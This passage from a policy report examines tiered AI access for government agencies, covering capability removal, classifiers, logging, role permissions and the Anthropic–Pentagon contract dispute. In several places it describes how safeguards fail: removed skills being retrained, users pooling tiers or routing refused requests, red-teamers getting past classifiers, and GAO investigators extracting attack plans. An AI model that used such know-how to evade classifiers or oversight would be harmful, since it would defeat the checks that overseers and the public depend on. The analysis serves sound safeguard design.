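| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 |
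| Hacking, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
| Hacking, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
| Hacking, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 |

The method clearly beats RMU in five of the six cases, but the comparison favours it. Jin and colleagues put the copies back before the further training and removed them again afterwards, so anything the model relearned about the hazardous subject could be stored in the copies and removed with them. The models treated with RMU had no removable parts. The result shows that a vendor can keep improving its own model without losing much of the separation, but not how well the public version would resist further training by an agency that received only that version.

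The removal also weakened some useful skills, lowering scores on a broad test of school and university subjects by about one to six points. In the biology experiments, health and biology made up 15% of the questions on this test but at least 57% of the drop, so a public-health laboratory using the cut version would notice the loss. The version for authorised customers was slightly weaker too, scoring 2 to 6 points lower on the hazardous subject than the original model with the same further training.

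### Kimi K3.1 Pro

These experiments all removed factual knowledge that a multiple-choice test or a text-prediction score can measure. Hacking is more of a practical skill, and in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare test of removing it from a leading commercial model. Moonshot was about to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, and said it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

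*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at attacking software as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work. It then tested two versions of the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

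The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The full training therefore added 57.2 points and the trimmed training 47.7, so about five sixths of the improvement came without the security material. Part of the reason may be that K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so the cuts applied only to later training and what K3 had already learned remained. The larger reason is probably that repairing programs and attacking them require many of the same skills.

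A small cut can still matter. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needs five such steps in a row and each succeeds independently, the chance of completing it falls from 0.905⁵ ≈ 61% to 0.81⁵ ≈ 35%. The practical difference is smaller because real attackers can retry a failed step.

If Moonshot had wanted tiers, it could have sold the uncut version to approved agencies and given everyone else the trimmed one. But the lower tier could still have exploited four out of five of the flaws, which is almost no limit under a least-privilege rule. A tax office with the trimmed version would have far more hacking ability than its work requires.

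### Versions for Velmark's agencies

Suppose Velmark's vendor has a model with removable modules for hacking, virology, nuclear physics and chemical weapons, and the modules work as well as the small experiments suggest. The tax office and the border police get none of them. The cyber defence agency gets hacking, and the foreign-intelligence service gets hacking and nuclear physics, because it watches foreign weapons programmes. A public-health laboratory gets virology. Velmark therefore needs four of the 16 possible versions.

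One training run covers all four versions, but the vendor still has to test each one. If it issues a new model every three months, that makes 16 rounds of testing a year instead of four. In each round, the vendor has to show that the removed skill is gone, that it stays gone after the kind of further training the agency will do, and that the agency's ordinary work hasn't suffered.

The last check is easy to neglect because removing one capability can unexpectedly damage others. When Jin and colleagues removed hacking knowledge from Gemma 4, its score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training recovered most of the loss. A vendor that tested only for hacking would have missed the drop and could have supplied a tax office with a model that was worse at maths.

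Old test results don't apply to new models either. In July, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Three months later, Kimi K3's successor solved well over twice as many tasks on Moonshot's test. If Velmark had based its tiers on the July assessment, they would have been out of date by the autumn.

Limiting a model's abilities has a large advantage for governments because the limits apply wherever the model runs. An agency whose copy lacks the virology module can't use it even on a classified network, where the vendor can't intervene. The vendor must leave the module out of the delivered copy, since an agency that controlled a switch could turn the module back on.

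The intelligence service could still try to train the missing skill back in. It has computers, skilled staff and probably the right documents, and Roland and colleagues expect that a determined effort would partly restore the skill even in a filtered model. But retraining would take time and somebody would have to order it, so the service couldn't pass it off as an accident, the way the FBI could with many of its improper searches.

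Virology has its own journals and vocabulary, so a program can find most of the text about it. Bulk-data analysis, one of the three columns in Velmark's grid, has no such boundary, so no single module holds it. A model that can compare tax returns with employers' reports can also compare travel histories, because both jobs consist of reading records, writing short programs and noticing what doesn't match. A vendor that removed those skills would leave the border police with a model that couldn't draft a report. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that finding software flaws lies between the two, because it draws on some specialised knowledge that a vendor can remove and much general programming skill that it can't. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate two skills that overlap heavily.

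A model can also use knowledge from a document it reads. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard reduced this ability, but every combination of safeguards they tried failed in their hardest test.

They point out that this weakness can be useful to a vendor that hosts its own model. The vendor could give every customer the same filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database on the dangerous subject. Velmark's health laboratory would have the database and the tax office wouldn't, and the vendor would test one model instead of four. The tier would then work much like an ordinary compartment, since it would control who can read certain documents. But the experiment tested only questions whose answers a non-expert could find in the passage, so it is unclear whether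 a filtered model could do a virologist's work from a library of papers.

### Combining tiers

Two people with different versions can pool what they have. If agency A has the set of capabilities S_A and agency B has S_B, staff who cooperate can draw on

S_A ∪ S_B

A joint team from the health laboratory and the cyber defence agency could use both virology and hacking capabilities, even though the vendor has granted no one both. So could one person with two accounts, such as a contractor who serves two agencies. A vendor can list the pairs of capabilities it considers dangerous and refuse to give both to the same person, but only if it knows who the users are. On a classified network, the agencies would have to enforce these limits themselves.

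The pool may be weaker than a single model with both modules, because people have to carry results from one version to the other and some problems need both kinds of knowledge at every step. Nobody has measured the difference. Roland and colleagues tested each subject separately, even with all the modules on, and didn't set tasks that require two at once. For a vendor with several modules, these joint tasks deserve testing first, because they would show whether two grants that look harmless separately add up to something the vendor would have refused.

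Model versions that differ in what they refuse are easier to combine, because they have the same skills. If one office in an agency has the version that refuses less, colleagues with the ordinary version can send that office the requests it refuses. The whole agency then effectively has access to the less restrictive version, unless someone checks who is making each request and for whom.

Any office in Velmark whose computers allow it can also bypass a vendor's tiers by downloading an open model. In Moonshot's own hacking test results, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, ahead of the trimmed Kimi. A vendor that withholds flaw-finding from the border police therefore denies them only the difference between its own model and the best free one. That difference was large in the spring of 2026, when Mythos had few rivals. By October, an agency that wanted to exploit known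 flaws could mostly do so with a downloaded model, and a vendor's tiers mattered mainly for the harder work that open models still couldn't do.

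## One shared model with filters, logs and instructions around it

A vendor can also give every agency the same model and vary the controls around it. This policy layer includes account rules, written instructions, classifiers and logs. Because the model's weights stay the same, the vendor doesn't have to train a version for each tier. But the limits apply only while whoever runs the layer keeps it switched on.

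### A request from the tax office

Suppose an official in Velmark's tax office gives the model 40,000 tax returns and asks which people seem to have hidden income. Her request goes through seven steps:

1. **Account check.** The software looks up her login and finds that she works in the fraud unit, whose tier includes bulk-data analysis. It can see who she is but not what she wants.
2. **Tier instructions.** The system adds text telling the model what this customer may do. This step supplies information and inspects nothing.
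3. **Input classifier.** A smaller program reads the request and the returns and estimates whether they break a rule.
4. **Model.** The model reads the instructions, the request and the returns, then answers or refuses. It may have no record of what she asked yesterday.
5. **Output classifier.** Another program reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.
6. **Log.** The system stores the login, the request, the answer and any alarms. If somebody keeps the log, it can connect this request with last week's.
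7. **Human review.** A person reads the exchanges that raised an alarm. An inspector inside the government could also open the case file, which a vendor's employee usually couldn't.

Now suppose that the official's superior picked those 40,000 people because they had given money to an opposition party. Nothing in the request reveals this, so all the automated steps would probably let it through. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a similar danger in a personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He imagines an American tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Each AI agent might behave well and still be unable to tell that its target was chosen for political reasons, whereas a human auditor may work it out from reading the news outside work.

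Who runs each step depends largely on where the model is hosted. The table shows likely arrangements. The middle column is the least certain because it depends on contracts that are mostly not public.

| Step | Public cloud | Government cloud | Disconnected classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Vendor admits the customer, which manages its own users | Cloud company and agency | Agency |
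| Tier instructions | Vendor and customer | Vendor, contractor or agency | Contractor or agency |
| Classifiers | Vendor | Vendor or cloud company | Agency, using whatever the vendor delivered |
| Model | Vendor, often on a cloud company's machines | Cloud company | Agency or contractor |
| Log | Vendor, unless it has promised not to keep one | Depends on the contract | Agency |
| Human review | Vendor's staff | Staff with the right clearance | Agency's inspectors |

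A single customer may use more than one of these arrangements. Vincent notes that the Pentagon's classified and unclassified systems differ in their suppliers, deployment methods and security levels.

Vendors disagree about keeping logs even on the public cloud. Anthropic requires business customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or answers and its staff can't review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that this has a drawback, because the existing checks judge each interaction separately and some serious risks become visible only across several.

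OpenAI's proposed Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal instead of the content. The company planned to start introducing it in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The system might suit an agency that doesn't want a vendor reading its work, but the vendor couldn't tell from the signal alone whether the official had a good reason for her request.

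### How well classifiers block known dangers

The most detailed evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic's tests of its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The team translated and reworded these examples to add variety, then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. The answer classifier updates its estimate of how likely the answer is to be harmful with every token, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

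In an automated test, the model guarded by classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, none of which had been used to train the classifiers. The same model without classifiers refused 14%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

Anthropic had invited 405 participants to attack an earlier prototype, offered them up to $15,000, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They extracted some harmful information but found no method that worked reliably across the test questions. However, the prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the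 classifier had flagged it. An agency that installs a classifier on its own machines therefore has to test the whole installation.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the method much cheaper. Their final system starts with a probe, a very small calculation on signals the model already produces while it writes. The probe checks every exchange, and a separate classifier checks only those it finds suspicious. For these, the system combines the two scores:

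final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The team ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic during December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, an agency sending a million requests a day would have 55,000 checked twice and 500 flagged. Some of the 500 might be dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be at most 0.05%.

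The table compares four designs. It sets the computing cost of the older design, which judges requests and answers separately, at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

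Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from the probe. The reduction in computing needed is more impressive. The check could now run almost anywhere, which matters for classified networks, where an agency has to supply its own computers.

Human testers also found serious weaknesses less often in the final system than in the others, though they did find one. No filter of this kind is perfect. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

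Anthropic's tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not agencies exceeding their missions. With weapons, the text of an exchange contains much of the evidence that it is dangerous, and the same content is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. A constitution for Velmark's tax office could allow audits of suspected fraud and forbid audits of political opponents, but a classifier would have little basis for learning the difference, because the two kinds of request can be identical.

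### Whether models obey role permissions

Tier instructions work only if the model follows them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that otherwise a junior analyst could get the same insight as an executive, or a hospital clerk could see information meant for clinicians. The paper tests this using two public collections of questions about databases, adding roles that may read only certain tables and columns. It also uses prompts from OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark by Sanyal and colleagues built around invented organisations with ranks and permissions. On OrgAccess, even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, struggled when several access rules interacted.

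Newer models probably do better, but small error rates add up. Suppose five rules apply to a request and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

The access check can also be built outside the instructions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares three designs: a small classifier that decides whether a role permits a request, a larger language model that makes the same decision, and a model trained to adjust its own answers to the user's role. The experiments include attempts to talk the system out of its rules and to plant false instructions. One dataset is adapted from existing training material and the other is synthetic, so the paper shows how to build such a check but can't establish how well it would work in a real tax office.

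If a permission can be defined as access to particular tables or columns, the database should enforce it before the model receives any data, because the model can't reveal a salary it hasn't received. Instructions are better kept for rules that ordinary software can't express, such as a ban on guessing taxpayers' political views. Role tests take the user's role as given and check whether it permits the request. The tax official has the right role and permission to read all 40,000 returns, so a model could get a perfect score on such a test and still help with the political audit.

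### A hundred bad requests in a million

Even a good classifier for requests outside an agency's mission would raise mostly false alarms, because such requests are rare. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Velmark's agencies send 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are out of mission. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

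95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 850 hours, or full-time work for more than 100 people. The reviewers would soon learn that almost every alarm is false, and might start dismissing them without much thought. If the classifier blocks requests instead of flagging them, it stops about 5,000 legitimate ones a day.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged, would reduce false alarms to about 500, and 16% of all alarms would be correct. But a mission classifier is unlikely to be as accurate because its task is harder.

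A second check can do more if it uses different evidence. Suppose software compares each flagged request with the agency's open cases, and this removes 98% of the false alarms but keeps 90% of the correct flags. About 100 false alarms and 86 correct flags remain, so nearly half are correct, and four reviewers can handle them. A second program reading the same words would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Pairing a classifier with a probe worked better than pairing it with another classifier, apparently because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's.

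The case files belong to the agency, so the second check has to run inside the government. For the tax office, the check should also run outside the fraud unit, since the unit's head chose the names.

Barak is more optimistic that safeguards can prevent mass surveillance. He argues that they don't have to be perfect, because anyone attempting it would have to evade them on a large scale without being noticed. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 10,000 of the million daily requests were out of mission, the same classifier would raise 9,500 true alarms and about 4,950 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

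This assumes that the classifier can recognise surveillance. A commenter on Barak's essay objected that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis without the surrounding context. Barak agreed that detecting it would require different methods from those used for biology or hacking, but thought the same general process of testing and improving safeguards could work. Large requests are another problem. The tax official's single request covers 40,000 people, and a government could watch a whole population with a fairly small number of large requests.

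### What Anthropic can see on classified networks

Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude Gov or the risk scores they receive. A deployed model doesn't change, so the company has to train a replacement to alter its behaviour, according to the undisputed facts in the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The replacement then has to pass tests by cloud providers and the Pentagon, so the company can't respond quickly if it learns of misuse.

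The vendor may not learn of misuse at all. The Intercept reports that Amodei told Bloomberg News he didn't know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

Customers may also resent a vendor that asks how its model is being used. The Pentagon's Emil Michael complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. If his account is right, this would have been a poor form of human review, because the company would have had to judge an operation it couldn't see, perhaps within minutes.

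Using the risk scores is more practical. An inspector inside the Pentagon but outside the unit using Claude could read them, look up the work behind the highest scores and suspend a user's access. Anthropic wouldn't need to see any secrets, but it would have to trust the inspector.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI says it has solved much of this problem. Its cloud service for the Pentagon's classified networks includes OpenAI's own "safety stack", a set of safeguards that includes classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

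OpenAI can update a classifier without training a new model, and it says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards. But to verify the red lines it would need to see a good deal:

- requests and answers over weeks or months, not just one at a time
- which unit each user works for, and where the data came from
- what officials do with the answers

The vendor's staff would also need the authority to block a request or suspend a unit without the Pentagon's consent, even though the contract permits all lawful purposes. Cleared employees would need permission to report what they saw to someone at the company who could end the contract.

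Little of this is public. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether its staff can read requests, how long anyone keeps the logs, or what cleared employees may report to their managers. Some commenters on Barak's essay assumed that OpenAI retains no data from the Pentagon, but nobody has confirmed this. If they are right, the safeguards may have to work on each interaction separately, as OpenAI's existing checks do for commercial customers whose data it does not retain.

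The contract's blacked-out "System Oversight" section might answer some of these questions. The papers released on xAI and Google have no such section, but those companies' classified contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may cover oversight.

The red line on autonomous weapons is the easiest to protect. Barak points out that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because jamming can't stop them, and that requires a model on board. A cloud-only model is therefore a poor fit, whatever the contract allows. He accepts that people may eventually use OpenAI's models to help select targets, but he wants extensive testing first.

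The other two are harder to verify. To check that no high-stakes decision is automated, OpenAI would have to know whether an official considered the model's recommendation or just clicked "approve", and the official does this after the answer has left OpenAI's system. With domestic surveillance, as with the tax office's 40,000 returns, the request may not show why someone chose the people it covers.

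Several people, some with an interest in the matter, have doubted OpenAI's account. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a news article that the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes. He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had cut off his company, as OpenAI announced its deal. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". Barak, who works for OpenAI and welcomed the deal, wrote that it was too soon to declare victory and that the real test would be the safeguards and the monitoring.

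OpenAI's claim is therefore believable for weapons that need a model on board. For surveillance, the company has described tools that could help it notice abuse, but it has published no evidence that it can tell abuse from lawful analysis.

### Changing the layer or changing the model

A vendor that wants tiers can use a policy layer, separate model variants or both. They differ in four ways that matter to a government:

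| | Policy layer | Model variant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Very fast for an account rule, slower for a classifier that needs new training | Slow, because each version needs training and tests |
| Revocation | Immediate if the vendor or a central office runs the layer | Easy on the vendor's machines, difficult once an agency has a copy |
| Auditability | Logs can show who asked for what, and which rule applied | Tests show what a version can do, not how anyone used it |
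| Dependence on the host | High, since whoever runs the machines can switch off the controls | Low for a missing skill, which stays missing wherever the model runs |

Policy layers are getting faster to change. With older classifiers, changing the rules meant collecting new examples of violations and retraining the classifier. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has released classifiers that take a written policy as input and apply it, so a customer can change the rules by editing the text. If Velmark's parliament banned the use of tax data for deportation, the tax office could add the rule to its filter the same day. The filter would still need testing, because a classifier can misapply a rule.

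The same speed lets an agency head loosen the rules overnight. The log should record every change to the rules as well as every request, and someone outside the agency should have to approve any change that widens access. Loosening a limit on a model variant's abilities takes longer and involves more people, which gives someone a chance to object.

Logs also create a risk, because a foreign spy who obtained a full record of an intelligence service's questions would learn what the service knows and what it is looking for. The service could keep the requests on its own network and send an outside inspector only the times, account names, case numbers and alarms. The inspector could then see that a unit had run 300 searches under one case number, but would need access to the requests to find out why.

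These differences suggest choosing the method for each capability separately. If a public-health laboratory needs virology and nobody else does, leaving virology out of the other agencies' copies of the model is safer than relying on a filter, particularly on a disconnected network. Bulk-data analysis has no module to leave out, so the vendor has to limit it through accounts, data permissions and logs. On a disconnected network, the agency that wants to search the data also runs those controls.

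## Contract terms and who enforces them

When an agency runs the controls itself, the vendor relies heavily on a usage clause, a contract term that lists what the customer may or may not do with the model. If an ordinary company breaks the clause, the vendor can close its account or take it to court. The clause is harder to enforce against a government, which makes the first decision about what the law allows, can change or end many of its contracts on its own authority, and can deny future work to a vendor that objects.

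Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American approach "regulation by contract". The rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual vendors. These agreements bind only their signatories, who can rewrite them without a vote. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes still apply, but nobody wrote them with military AI in mind. According to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Europe's general AI law excludes defence entirely. A vendor that sells to a European army therefore can't rely on it either.

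### What happens when an agency breaks the clause

Suppose Velmark follows American contract rules, and its vendor's contract forbids the border police from using the model to track journalists. The vendor reads in a newspaper that the police have done this. The police reply that the search was part of a lawful smuggling inquiry.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, and disputes go through a procedure under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman explains that the contractor must typically keep performing while it pursues its claim, that the remedy is usually money, and that a decision may come months or years after the use in question. The vendor would therefore keep serving the border police during the dispute. Money is also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. The police have paid their bills, so the vendor has little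 measurable financial loss, and the journalist isn't a party to the contract.

Many AI deals probably fall outside those rules. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, to which the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply. The dispute procedure, termination rights and remedies therefore depend on what the parties negotiated. A vendor with enough bargaining power could obtain the right to suspend service immediately, while one that rushes the negotiations could end up with no useful dispute procedure.

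Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an other transaction agreement. OpenAI didn't say what type of agreement it had signed when it announced its classified deal in February 2026, and Tillipman objected that nobody could judge whether the deal's limits were enforceable without knowing. Papers that The Intercept later obtained describe OpenAI's February document as an amendment to its July 2025 prototype deal, which suggests that it is also an other transaction agreement. If so, whether OpenAI must keep serving the Pentagon during a dispute depends on the deal's wording.

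A vendor may also have the right to end the contract, but doing so doesn't undo what the agency has already done, and it withdraws the model from everyone the contract covers, including the border officers who only use it to write up interviews. The government may also try to stop the vendor from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

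### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The dispute began over a usage clause. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

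Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it found the terms unacceptable.

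The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command already limit the armed forces, and that suppliers should not add further limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put this position into an AI strategy memo. It required any-lawful-use language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite behave as their makers intend.

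The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the first implied that it was a danger.

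Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military suppliers from any commercial activity with the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael provided the written justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department more than the law does, and rose further when the company took a hostile tone in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft and said the two sides were "very close".

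Hegseth had used two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on sabotage of military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: court blocks the measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
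| View of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | A reasonable response to a risk |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had not given Anthropic a chance to respond first. The 2010 law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. It allows exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the Pentagon had recorded no alternatives. By then the Pentagon had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

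Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but gave it no right to keep its red lines in a contract, since she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thinks she went too far. He works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief for the Pentagon's side in Washington. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical model reserves control over lawful military uses.

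The judges in Washington found that kind of argument more persuasive. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as a reason for limits. According to a Reuters report in Defense News, Katsas and Rao held in September that the Pentagon could reasonably designate the company a supply risk after it refused to allow the two uses, and they rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

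This decision matters more for access tiers because under it a vendor's insistence on a limit can help justify excluding that vendor from defence work. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

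The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. At the start of December, Anthropic had defeated one designation and remained under the other. The Pentagon had planned to move the last of its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent, so that work might not return even if Anthropic wins completely.

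### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal. The central clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that it follows applicable law, meets operational requirements and respects established "safety and oversight protocols". Other clauses cite particular laws and policies on surveillance and weapons. After protests from the public and from AI company employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two additions on 2 March. Axios saw the wording before anyone had formally signed it:

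- Consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.
- "The Department understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information.

The mention of commercial data was a real improvement. The earlier text had named only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to analyse location records and browsing histories bought from data brokers.

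OpenAI defends the contract by saying that it refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon can't expand its permitted uses by loosening those rules later. The company also relies on running the model in its own cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff. In September it told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects its red lines.

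Critics doubt that the freeze would hold. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous Astral Codex Ten readers who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the central clause refers to applicable law without a date, and argues that later clauses don't automatically override it. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive on autonomous weapons in 2027, OpenAI could point to a clause that cites the version of 25 January 2023, while the Pentagon could point to the general permission in the central clause. Even the 2023 version requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

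The post predates the 2 March additions, which answer its complaint about purchased data, at least on paper. Tillipman's criticisms apply to the new wording too. She notes that "intentionally" may exclude surveillance that happens as a by-product. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it profiles 50 Americans in the process, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended to watch them. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered foreseeable by-products would fix this. The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal.

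"The Department understands" is weaker than "this clause prohibits" because it records one party's reading. Still, a programme that deliberately searched purchased data on millions of Americans would be hard to reconcile with the amended text. It is less clear how the text applies to incidental results or sincere disagreements about the law.

In such a disagreement the government's reading prevails at first, and sometimes for years. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of President George W. Bush's lawyers, who concluded that he could authorise the mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, and Congress eventually ended it. If a vendor bound by an all-lawful-purposes clause had learned of the programme at all and objected, it would have faced an official legal opinion that the programme was lawful. According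 to Tillipman, the main difference between the two companies' approaches is that Anthropic wanted bans it could interpret and enforce itself, while OpenAI described similar limits by reference to laws that the government interprets.

### Google and the released contracts

The Pentagon soon reached classified agreements with Google and xAI as well. Hegseth's memo required any-lawful-use language in both. When The Intercept published the contracts it had obtained, it was still waiting for the government to release these two, which would show whether Google secured anything like OpenAI's surveillance clause.

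The released papers do include the July 2025 prototype deals with all four companies, and the deals share much of their wording. The companies agreed to refine their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. They also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which could brief them on missions and threats. The companies would report on their models' performance, forecast risks and join simulated crises. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI.

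Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this closeness casts doubt on the contractual limits the companies claim to have set. It might also help a vendor write more precise mission limits, since the vendor has heard how a command plans to use its model. But being briefed on planned work doesn't entitle the vendor to inspect that work.

### One clause for every agency

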